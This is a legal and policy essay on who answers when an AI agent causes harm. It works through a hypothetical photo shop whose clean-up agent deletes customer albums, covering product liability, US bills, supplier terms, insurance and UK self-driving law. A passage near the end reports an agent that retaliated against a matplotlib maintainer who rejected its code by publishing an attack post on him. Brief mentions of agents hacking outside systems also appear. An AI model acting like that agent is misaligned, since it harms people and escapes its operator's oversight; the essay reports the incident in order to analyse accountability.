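American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which makes product liability law hard to apply to it. In Garcia v Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued the company behind a chatbot service after her teenage son took his own life. The magazine Reason (2025) expected the case to help clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned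 the ideas expressed in its conversations.

That distinction would favour the photo shop's customers, who are complaining about a deletion, not about anything the agent wrote. But the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and her ruling does not bind other courts. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was never a verdict on whether the app was defective.

#### When the loss is only money

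Another obstacle is the economic loss rule, which in most states generally bars people from using product liability law to recover lost money when there was no physical injury or damage to property other than the product itself. They must rely on a contract, and the photo shop's customers have none with the vendor. The rule keeps a single fault from producing almost endless claims for lost business.

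The customers would argue that the albums were their property and that the agent destroyed them. American courts have disagreed about whether electronic files count as property in such cases. If the court rejected the argument, the customers could prove the design was bad and still lose. The EU directive avoids this problem for private data by listing the destruction of that data as a type of damage.

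### A safeguard costing 1,000 euros

In United States v Carroll Towing (1947), a barge had broken loose and sunk while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. American courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether a product should have had a different design.

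Suppose the vendor could make the clean-up agent move large deletions into a holding area for thirty days before erasing them. The extra storage and engineering cost 1,000 euros a year per shop. Without the holding area, a shop that approves everything has a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing 600,000 euros:

P × L = 0.01 × 600,000 = 6,000 euros a year

The safeguard costs a sixth of the expected loss, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. It would be worth having even if it saved the albums in only one case out of five, and it would probably save them much more often. If each of the 4,000 customers opens an album once a year on average, about 330 of them will do so within any thirty days, and one complaint is enough to start a recovery.

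If an employee already reviews large deletions in the morning and catches nine in ten wrong requests, the remaining expected loss is only 600 euros a year, and the holding area no longer pays for itself. The vendor would say its default refusal has the same effect, because an agent that refuses every large deletion cannot lose albums that way.

That argument depends on how many shops keep the default. Suppose 100 of the vendor's 1,000 shops skip the prompts. Giving all 1,000 the holding area would cost 1 million euros a year and prevent an expected loss of 600,000 euros, which fails the test. But the vendor could switch the holding area on only when an operator skips the prompts, which would cut the cost to 100,000 euros and keep the same benefit. So having few careless operators does not excuse a vendor that can target the safeguard at them.

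This suggests that if a product's main job is to delete customers' files, an unattended mode that doesn't make deletions recoverable is defectively designed. The vendor knows what the files are and where they go, and a holding area for deleted files barely interferes with the work. Operators who must erase something at once, for example to comply with a privacy request, could name those files individually.

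The conclusion is weaker for a general coding agent, which can run almost any command on almost any system. Its vendor cannot promise that everything the agent deletes will be recoverable, but can still guard against the most dangerous deletions. Claude Code counts down before deleting a critical folder, even in modes that otherwise skip prompts, which is evidence that a limited safeguard is feasible. A claimant would have to show that a similar safeguard was feasible for the files in question.

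### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would change how American law treats these cases. None had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. People could then sue in federal court without first having to persuade the court that software is a product. The bill draws partly on the American Legislative Exchange Council's model product liability statute, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains, so much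 of it would be familiar to American courts.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, defines a developer broadly enough to include both the company that trained the photo shop's model and the vendor of its agent. They could be liable for a careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Unexpected skills and behaviours count as part of the design. Harm includes financial injury, so the economic loss problem would not arise for claims under the bill.

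To show that the design was careless, the customers would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, and the holding area is an obvious candidate. They would not have to prove this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The claim for a dangerous defective condition is one of strict liability, so it does not require carelessness, but the drafting leaves it unclear whether customers must still prove an alternative design. The answer could decide cases where no practical safeguard existed.

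Under the bill, operators are liable only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it, so an operator who uses it as the developer intended is not liable. A shop that skipped the prompts despite an instruction to do so only in isolated environments may have misused the agent. But the vendor would struggle to call that misuse if the shop was following an instruction in the product's own error message to use the flag. Forgetting to keep a backup would not be enough to make the shop liable.

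If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss an operator who is not otherwise liable under the bill. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the operator takes the developer's place. According to Durbin and Hawley's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the operator could then seek repayment from the developer, though that right would be worth little to the photo shop if its vendor were bankrupt.

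#### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley also worked with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026. The bill followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley said of agents at a hearing the day before the announcement, "At the end of the day, they're a product." He planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

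The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and allow criminal and civil penalties. The reported terms are stricter for developers than the phrase "reckless design" implies. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. A developer that "should have known" may only have been careless, whereas recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger. Operators would reportedly be liable only if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking.

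This bill would probably not help the photo shop's customers, because the agent did not break in. The shop had given it permission to enter the storage and delete files. Press reports also differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so.

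#### The CLAIM Act draft

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The photo shop's customers are clearly third parties, since they neither bought the agent nor chose to use it. The draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

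The difference matters most when no safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose the holding area cost 7,000 euros a year instead of 1,000. Under Hand's test, the developer would not be careless if it declined to spend that much to prevent an expected loss of 6,000. The customers would then bear the loss unless they could recover it from the shop. Under a rule that ignores reasonable care, the developer would pay them and could raise its prices to cover the cost. It would also have a reason to look for a cheaper safeguard, because every loss it prevented would save it money.

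### The White House prefers lawsuits to rules

The Trump administration partly agrees that the makers should answer, though for a different reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules, according to Stanciuc's summary of a Bloomberg report.

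Holding the makers responsible would require existing law to cover them, and several experts doubt that it does. The federal hacking law generally requires proof of intent, which is difficult when no person meant an agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

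Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic about civil law at the September hearing, arguing that state tort law and the FTC's powers over unfair practices were flexible enough to provide some accountability. But he also asked Congress to make developers and operators strictly liable for serious physical injury or death in AI-related cyber incidents, LaCasse reports.

Preferring liability therefore doesn't settle whether Congress should act. Bessent's statement that creators are liable describes the AI LEAD Act or the CLAIM Act better than current American law. Under current law, the customers' claims may fail because software is not a product in their state or because files are not property.

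### General-purpose models and disabled safeguards

Developers object that they cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The company that trained the photo shop's model may have thousands of business customers and not know that one of them runs a photo shop. The UK taskforce gave this argument considerable weight in cases where a bad actor misuses AI. It thought a developer would usually be liable only if the AI was obviously dangerous or if the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and failed to use it. Developers of AI with a more general purpose would be liable only in more extreme circumstances.

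The objection is weaker when nobody misused anything. A developer that sells a model for use in agents can foresee that some agents will have permission to delete files, even if it has never heard of the shop. The objection is weaker still for the vendor, which chose the photo storage market and knew the harm a wrong deletion would do. So the vendor should usually answer for letting the model erase albums without a check, and the developer for faults it could have found by testing the model on ordinary agent work.

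A model state law by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would give that difference less weight. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. A vendor that connects a frontier model to a deletion tool may not have altered the model at all, although the tool makes the error destructive. Customers would gain a defendant with money, but the developer could have to pay for the vendor's decision.

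The makers also object to paying when operators switch safeguards off. If makers must pay regardless, operators have less reason to be careful, and careful operators bear part of the cost. Suppose 200 of the vendor's 1,000 shops skip the prompts, and their expected losses are 1.2 million euros a year. If the vendor spreads this cost evenly, each shop pays 1,200 euros a year, including the 800 that kept the default.

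The vendor can reduce this problem by charging more for the dangerous mode. If it charged 6,000 euros a year for skipping prompts without a holding area and 1,000 with one, the photo shop would have a clear reason to choose the holding area. The vendor can do this only if it can see how customers configure the product, and a shop that runs the software on its own machines may be able to hide its settings or change them later.

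Pricing also doesn't remove the shop's own fault, so a shop that ignored a clear warning and kept no backup should still bear part of the cost. The EU's approach allows for this without making the customers work out the shares. They can recover in full from the maker of a defective agent, and the maker can then seek the shop's share from the shop. But if the agent was not defective, the customers have no claim against the makers under the directive and would have to sue the shop instead.

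## The view that contracts and insurance should divide the loss

A vendor and a shop that are likely to argue over how to divide a loss could agree on the shares before anything goes wrong. Supporters of this view want them to do so by contract, and to insure whatever neither side wants to bear. The shop knows what the albums are worth and whether a backup exists, and the vendor knows how often its agents list the wrong files. Together they can agree who reads approval requests, who keeps copies and who pays if both precautions fail, and set a price to match, rather than leave a judge to reconstruct all of that afterwards.

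The economist Ronald Coase made the classic argument for bargaining in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If people can bargain for free, they will choose the cheapest way of dealing with a harm, whoever the law makes liable. Suppose the thirty-day holding area for deleted files costs 1,000 euros a year and saves 5,400 euros by preventing nine in ten losses. If the vendor had to pay for lost albums, it would build the holding area. If the shop had to pay, it would offer the vendor more than 1,000 euros to build it. But Coase also stressed that bargaining is usually costly, and when it is, it matters a great deal who the law makes liable.

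English law gives companies wide freedom to divide losses by contract. A&O Shearman report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way companies in the AI supply chain allocate liability among themselves, subject to the ordinary controls on unfair exclusions.

### What agent suppliers put in their terms

Suppliers of AI agents publish their standard terms, which show what a small business gets if it does not negotiate. The clearest clause on unattended use comes from Anysphere, which makes Cursor and now sells it as Grok Build. Under its *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for business customers, a customer who enables any feature that runs the agent's code without manual review assumes all the risks, expressly including data loss, and is solely responsible for having suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring. The company's *Terms of Service*, for people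 who sign up on their own, contain the same clause.

The clause applies only if the customer turned on automatic execution, a feature Anysphere promises to label clearly. In the January 2026 bug report about Cursor, a deletion ran even though the user's checking program had returned "ask". A customer in that position who had never turned on automatic execution could argue that the clause does not apply.

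OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on its personal agents, called Dots, and "related agentic features". The section makes users responsible for what the agents do on their behalf and requires them to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. OpenAI does not specify whether the review has to come before the action. Reading the log the next morning might count as review, but it would not restore albums the agent deleted overnight. It is also unclear whether the section covers Codex, which has its own short section about licences for generated code.

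Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no clause on unattended runs. The customer must work out where human review is appropriate and is responsible for all activity under its account. A sole trader who runs Claude Code on an individual plan comes under Anthropic's consumer terms instead, which make users responsible for everything they submit and for all actions.

Other suppliers have taken the same approach. The *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also leaves the customer to judge where human review is needed, and disclaims liability for a failure to review output. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) announced that the web-hosting company had rewritten its terms to clarify "shared responsibility" when AI acts on a customer's account. But under a clause in those terms quoted by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, Vercel is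 not responsible for any loss arising from actions that AI takes on the customer's behalf.

The supplier of a general-purpose agent has good reason to include clauses like these, because it cannot tell whether the agent is tidying a test folder or deleting the only copy of somebody's wedding pictures. But the clauses also give the shop a duty to supervise that it cannot perform while everyone is asleep, unless it arranges some precaution beforehand. They may also help the shop's customers, because a shop that accepted in writing that it must provide safeguards would struggle to argue later that it didn't know they were necessary.

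### Promises, exclusions and caps

A warranty is a contractual promise about a product. OpenAI (in the May 2025 version of its business agreement) and Anysphere both promise business customers that the product will broadly match its documentation. If a shop's rule against large deletions should block them according to the manual but stops working after an update, the shop can claim for a broken promise without proving that anyone was careless. Anthropic makes no promise about performance and supplies its services "as is".

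A liability cap limits how much a party must pay. The suppliers' standard terms differ in what they promise, what they exclude and when the cap applies:

| Supplier and contract | Promise about performance | Lost data | Cap on liability | Main exceptions to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, business | Substantially as documented | Excluded, even as a direct loss | 12 months' payments | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities |
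| Anysphere, self-serve | None | Not named | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None listed |
| OpenAI, business, May 2025 | As documented in all material respects | Not named | 12 months' payments | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities |
| Anthropic, business | None | Listed among excluded indirect losses | 12 months' fees | Indemnities |

OpenAI has since replaced its 2025 agreement, but the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the same exceptions to the liability cap, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026).

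The exclusion of lost data may matter more to the photo shop than the cap does. Anysphere's terms exclude lost data whether the loss is direct or indirect, and the exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct apply only to the cap. A shop bound by those terms could prove that the agent broke a documented rule and still recover nothing for the albums, unless the governing law overrode the exclusion.

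Under Anthropic's wording, a shop could argue that deleted albums are a direct loss and so fall outside the exclusion. Courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, but Anthropic has included a clause under which neither party counts as the drafter.

Suppliers offer even less protection for features they label as a beta or preview. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for these to $1,000 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is less, while OpenAI and Anysphere accept no liability. An operator should therefore check whether the unattended mode, or the second model that reviews actions, is still a preview.

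Contracts can also contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually when an outsider sues. All three suppliers give business customers an indemnity for intellectual property claims, with exceptions, but none promises to pay when an outsider sues because an agent deleted something. If the photo shop used one of these products, it might get help with a claim that the agent's output infringed a copyright, but it would get no such help if the 4,000 customers with missing albums sued.

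### The photo shop and the cap

Suppose the vendor charges the shop 24,000 euros a year and caps its liability at one year's fees. An update disables the shop's rule against large deletions, the agent destroys the albums, and the shop has to compensate its customers in full. Even if the vendor admits that it broke its promise, the shop bears most of the loss:

600,000 − 24,000 = 576,000 euros

The shop recovers 4 per cent at most. It would get less if its fees had been lower in the past year, or if the vendor had excluded lost data.

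The cap also gives the vendor less reason to prevent losses. For a shop that approves everything, the vendor's expected payment is 1 per cent of 24,000 euros, or 240 euros a year, although the expected loss is 6,000. If liability were its only motive, the vendor would not spend 1,000 euros a year on a holding area to save less than 240. It also would not hurry to make the 500,000-euro correction that halves the error rate. Across a thousand such shops, the correction would save the vendor 120,000 euros a year and take more than four years to pay for itself. Fear of losing customers might still persuade the vendor to act sooner.

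A defender of contracts would answer that the shop can pay for the safeguard. If the vendor offered the holding area for 1,500 euros a year, a shop with an expected loss of 6,000 euros should accept. The vendor could also sell a higher cap. Raising it to 600,000 euros would add 5,760 euros a year to the vendor's expected costs, so a shop might pay about 30,000 euros instead of 24,000. Some shops would rightly refuse because they could buy a backup for less.

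A contract can divide the loss sensibly only if the shop knows its risk. The vendor has much better figures on that risk than the shop does, but little reason to disclose them to a customer who bears the loss. A shop that believes its agent never makes mistakes will accept almost any cap on the vendor's liability.

It also matters whether the shop can negotiate. Large customers sometimes can, and under Anysphere's agreement an individually agreed order form overrides the standard terms. A small business usually accepts the standard terms. Anthropic can change its terms on thirty days' notice without the customer's signature, and a customer who objects can leave. Shopping around may not help much, because ConductAtlas has identified clauses of this type at 281 of the 343 platforms it compares, although its examples include broad disclaimers as well as caps.

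### Limits on contracting out

The shop's 4,000 customers never agreed to the vendor's terms, so the cap does not reduce any claim they have against the vendor. Article 15 of the EU directive on defective products bars a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive to the person harmed. If the agent was defective, the vendor might owe the customers 600,000 euros for the deletion, whereas it would have owed 24,000 euros if only the shop had sued.

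Contracts can still determine who bears the loss in the end. Once the vendor has paid the customers, it may be able to claim some of the money back from the shop or the developer, and these companies can agree on their shares in advance. The directive also lets a manufacturer that uses a small software maker's component agree not to seek repayment from that maker. The contract view is most defensible in this form, where customers can claim from a company that made the defective product and the companies can share the cost as they like.

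The shop's power to cap its liability in its own terms is limited because its customers are consumers. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader cannot exclude liability for failing to provide a service with reasonable care, or limit it to less than the price the consumer paid, and even a higher limit must be fair. Under EU law, standard terms do not bind consumers if they are seriously one-sided and contrary to good faith. If the shop carelessly let an agent destroy family albums, a term limiting its liability to a month's storage fee would probably not be enforceable.

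Businesses have less protection against one another, but English law gives them some. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that limits its liability for negligence must show that the limit is reasonable. If the limit is a fixed sum, the court considers whether the company could have paid more and whether it could have bought insurance. This test would help the photo shop, because a vendor with a thousand clients can probably insure itself more easily than any of them can.

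But the supplier usually chooses which country's law applies. British and EU customers contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary under Irish law, and any dispute they cannot settle informally goes to a single arbitrator in Dublin. Anysphere chooses the law and courts of Texas unless the law of the customer's country prohibits this. A customer with a claim of 24,000 euros may give up because of the cost of arguing it in another country.

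### The squeezed middle

The photo shop is a clear case of the "squeezed middle" that A&O Shearman describe. Consumer law largely prevents it from limiting what it owes its customers, and the cap on the vendor's liability means it can recover little of that money from the vendor.

The vendor can be in the same position with the company that supplies its AI model. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires business customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to the customers' own applications, and the agreement's liability cap does not apply to indemnities. If the vendor had built the clean-up agent on an OpenAI model and the shop's customers sued OpenAI, the vendor might have to reimburse OpenAI in full. If they sued the vendor instead, the vendor could normally recover from OpenAI no more than it had paid OpenAI in the last twelve months.

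Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, covering outsiders' claims related to data the customer or its users supplied, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. The indemnity might not cover a claim about deleted albums. But the vendor's agent presumably sent the model a list of the files, so the parties could dispute whether the claim is "related to" that data.

A vendor's size helps it cover isolated accidents. Suppose it pays the developer 2,000 euros a year for each of its thousand shops, and the most it can recover from the developer is one year's fees. That 2 million euros would cover three destroyed archives at 600,000 euros each. But if a faulty model update caused the same mistake at twenty shops in one night, the loss would be 12 million. The vendor could reduce its exposure by negotiating terms with the developer as generous as those it offers the shops. Otherwise, it needs enough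 capital or insurance to cover the difference.

### What insurance could do

Insurance could replace the shop's small chance of ruin with a predictable bill. An insurer that covered many shops like this one, all of which approve every deletion, might charge each 7,500 euros a year, with 6,000 for the expected loss and the rest for the insurer's own costs.

The premium could also restore some of the incentive to prevent mistakes that the vendor's cap weakens. If the shop added a morning check that caught nine in ten wrong requests, its premium would fall to 750 euros at the same markup. The shop would save 6,750 euros a year in premiums for 200 in wages, so even an owner who had never seen an agent make a mistake would have a reason to check.

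The insurer would need to know that the check was happening and have a good estimate of the error rate. It would also worry about shops that all use the same agent, because a faulty update could reach every shop on the same night. House fires in different towns, by contrast, are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can rely on only a few happening at once.

#### What ordinary policies leave out

Many American businesses have a general liability policy based on a standard form from the Insurance Services Office. The form covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data, and it separately excludes lost or corrupted data. The standard policy would therefore not cover the albums even if a careless night clerk had deleted them.

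In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm arising out of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images or code). An agent that writes its own deletion commands probably fits that description. The exclusion does not depend on human approval or logs, so checking every deletion would not help a shop avoid it. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and management liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

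Cyber insurance is more promising because it is meant for digital losses. However, many policies cover losses from a security breach, and some also cover those from a system failure. The photo shop's loss may not count as either, because the agent did not break in and the storage system worked as designed when it carried out the command. Before relying on a policy, the shop should ask the insurer in writing whether it covers a mistaken deletion by software that had permission to delete.

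#### Cover written for AI

Some insurers have started to cover AI losses that others exclude. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched AI liability cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London. The cover was designed to pay when an AI product performs worse than the insurer expected after assessing it. That would help a shop whose agent got worse after an update. It is poorly suited to the ordinary wrong request, because an agent that gets one large deletion in a thousand wrong is performing as the assessment would have predicted.

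The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard calls for logs of what the system does. Insurers need these logs to investigate claims and to check that customers used their agents in the way they had described.

A condition that a person must approve risky actions would be much harder to meet with an unattended agent. The shop could meet it by holding large deletions until morning. Even a truthful answer on an application form can go out of date. Suppose the shop tells its insurer that the software refuses large deletions unless an employee approves them. Six months later, an employee adds the flag that skips permissions so that the nightly job doesn't stall. Depending on the policy and the governing law, the insurer may then be able to reduce or refuse payment. Whoever changes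 the agent's settings therefore needs to know what the company told its insurer.

The shop's liability insurance helps customers only if the shop is liable. If the shop took reasonable care and promised nothing more in its contracts, its insurer owes them nothing. The shop could buy a policy that compensates customers for lost albums regardless of fault, but it would pay the premium while customers would get most of the benefit.

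## The view that the law should name someone in advance

The photo shop's customers have no contract with the vendor or the developer, so after a loss they may have to sue several companies to find out which one owes them anything. Supporters of naming someone in advance want legislators to decide who must take responsibility for each kind of machine and what that party must do. Nobody could lawfully run the machine until someone had accepted the role.

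Naming someone in advance can solve two problems. Sometimes nobody knows who is behind an agent, and a register of owners would help. In the photo shop case, everyone knows who the parties are but not which of them should have prevented the deletion, so the customers need a law that assigns duties. As written, Britain's law on self-driving vehicles does both.

### Who answers for a driverless car

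The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* implements a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, according to the *Explanatory Notes* (2024). Under the Act, the government authorises a vehicle if it can drive safely and legally with nobody watching the road. The authorisation lists each self-driving feature, where it may operate, and whether it needs a person on board who could take over.

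Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The company has general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally, which would include the effects of a software update. It must be competent, reputable and financially sound. Its name goes into a public register, and the authorisation has no effect until then.

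The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver. Officials must assume that nothing can be proved about this hypothetical driver's state of mind, so they avoid the problem that the judges faced in Quoine v B2C2.

The "user-in-charge" is a person who could take the controls while the car drives itself. This person is not criminally liable for how the car drives, but must still be licensed and fit to drive, pay any tolls, and answer for where they leave the car. They lose this protection if they tamper with the equipment to use self-driving where it is not authorised.

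Some cars will have to be able to ask the user to take over. The user must be able to notice the request and have enough time to act on it, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. When the time runs out, the car must give a second alert and respond safely if the user still has not taken over. The user is then liable like any other driver from the end of that time. But if the car responds unsafely and an offence results, the user stays protected from liability for it.

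An approval prompt that nobody answers raises the same difficulty. The Act divides the responsibility beforehand, so that the user has to respond and the company has to make the car safe if the user does not. (Whether an AI agent can stop as safely as a car is a separate question.)

When there is nobody on board to ask, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Anyone who uses a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it commits an offence unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. People who could not reasonably have known that one of these conditions was not met have a defence.

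The Act mostly covers regulation and criminal liability. Compensation comes under an older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the car's insurer pays crash victims first and can then claim from whoever was at fault.

Under this scheme, the vendor would be responsible for keeping the agent safe through every update, and the photo shop would be responsible for noticing trouble and reacting to it. If an update disabled the shop's rule against large deletions, the vendor would be responsible, and no court would need to decide whether a careful shop would have retested the rule. The Act also covers something like an unannounced change of default, because a user who relies on a withdrawn authorisation keeps the protection if they could not reasonably have known that the government had withdrawn it.

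#### How much of the Act is in force

Very little of this applies yet. The UK Parliament's official text, up to date to 12 June 2026, marks all of Part 1 as "prospective", meaning not in force. Part 1 creates the self-driving entity and the operator's licence. Most of Part 5, which sets up permits for driverless taxi and bus services, began on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in effect, and its consultation on a draft ran until 9 September. Without an authorised vehicle there can be no user-in-charge, so the new protection does not yet cover anyone. The government hopes self-driving vehicles will be in use by 2027, according to Highways News' *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

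Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 under older rules. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the city's transport authority licensed the cars as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the car even while the software is driving. No operator in London had completed the first stage of the new permit process. The older rules also name someone in advance, but the value of doing so depends on who is named, and the driver can take the wheel but has no say over the software.

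### Brokers and the limits on automated trading

American securities regulators use brokers as gatekeepers, because investors reach a stock exchange through them. Many investors trade with software that is too fast for anyone to approve each order. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which makes the broker responsible for controls on all orders sent under its identity, including those from a customer's own software.

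The broker must set limits on total exposure in advance and stop orders that would exceed them. It must also stop orders that are plainly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these limits and checks, so a customer cannot raise a limit that is blocking its trading program. The broker must review the system regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the system complies.

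#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The case of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, shows how the rule applies when a firm breaks it. The account comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched the old program on. The old program originally counted completed trades so that it could stop when it had filled an order. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the program again.

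On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. It kept sending new orders for each of them because it could no longer detect that they were complete. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior employees then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. The system kept trading while the engineers searched for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made those servers malfunction in the same way.

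Under the rule, the SEC did not have to decide whether the technician, the programmers of 2005 or their managers were most at fault, because Knight itself had a duty to have working limits and did not have them. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

But the rule did not prevent the accident, although it had applied to Knight for a year. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful. A penalty would matter more at the photo shop, because the loss falls on the customers first.

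The shop's nearest equivalent to a broker is the company that rents it storage, since every deletion passes through that company's systems. Suppose the storage company refused to erase more than forty customers' albums in one night unless the shop's owner lifted the limit. A wrong request could then cost at most 6,000 euros instead of 600,000, even if the vendor's update had disabled the shop's own rule. But the storage company knows less than anyone about which files are worth keeping, so it would also block correct large deletions, which someone at the shop would still have to deal with in the morning.

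### An agent that nobody claimed

Regulators easily found Knight, but the operator of an AI agent can be much harder to find. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human behind new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners.

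The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh, according to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which takes its title from Shambaugh's own account. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of "gatekeeping".

Nobody came forward for days, and the agent stayed active on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. In a second post, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability". He argued that hiring, journalism and law all depend on being able to trace an action to an individual.

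The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh but remained anonymous. Shambaugh described the exchange in a later post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces. The operator called the project a social experiment and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. The agent ran on scheduled tasks, and when it reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". It used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

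If the agent had carried an identifier that led to its operator, Shambaugh could have asked the operator on the first day to switch it off. He made that request when he later had someone to ask, and the account then became inactive. The identifier would also have given him a defendant if he had wanted to sue for defamation.

An identifier would not have shown how the post came about. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote it without instruction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent. His only record of the agent's activity was of what it did on GitHub. A name would have given him somebody to question, but he would still have needed evidence to check the answers.

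### Identifiers and registers for agents

Several proposals would make such an identifier normal. The newsletter AI Frontiers reports that a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies discussed how agent IDs could link an agent's actions to registered records. Investigators eventually traced the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 to OpenAI, but the newsletter warns that the next attack may be harder to attribute. Gillian Hadfield (2026) proposes legal regimes for registering and identifying autonomous agents, arguing that law needs institutions to make and apply rules as well as the rules themselves.

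Deciding what should have the identifier is harder. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent may be several running copies based on different models. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an agent's actions to a person, from "thick" identification, which would also identify the agent itself as a distinct and lasting unit. The photo shop's customers and Shambaugh need only the thin kind, because they want to find a person who can explain, pay or turn the agent off.

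Even thin identification becomes difficult when agents delegate work to other agents. Srinivasan (2026) notes that a deployer may not know which agents further down the chain acted on its behalf. If the photo shop's agent passed the search for duplicates to a second agent, which passed it to a third, each agent could have a registered owner and the customers might still not know whose agent had chosen the albums. To find out, they would need a record of what the agents passed to one another.

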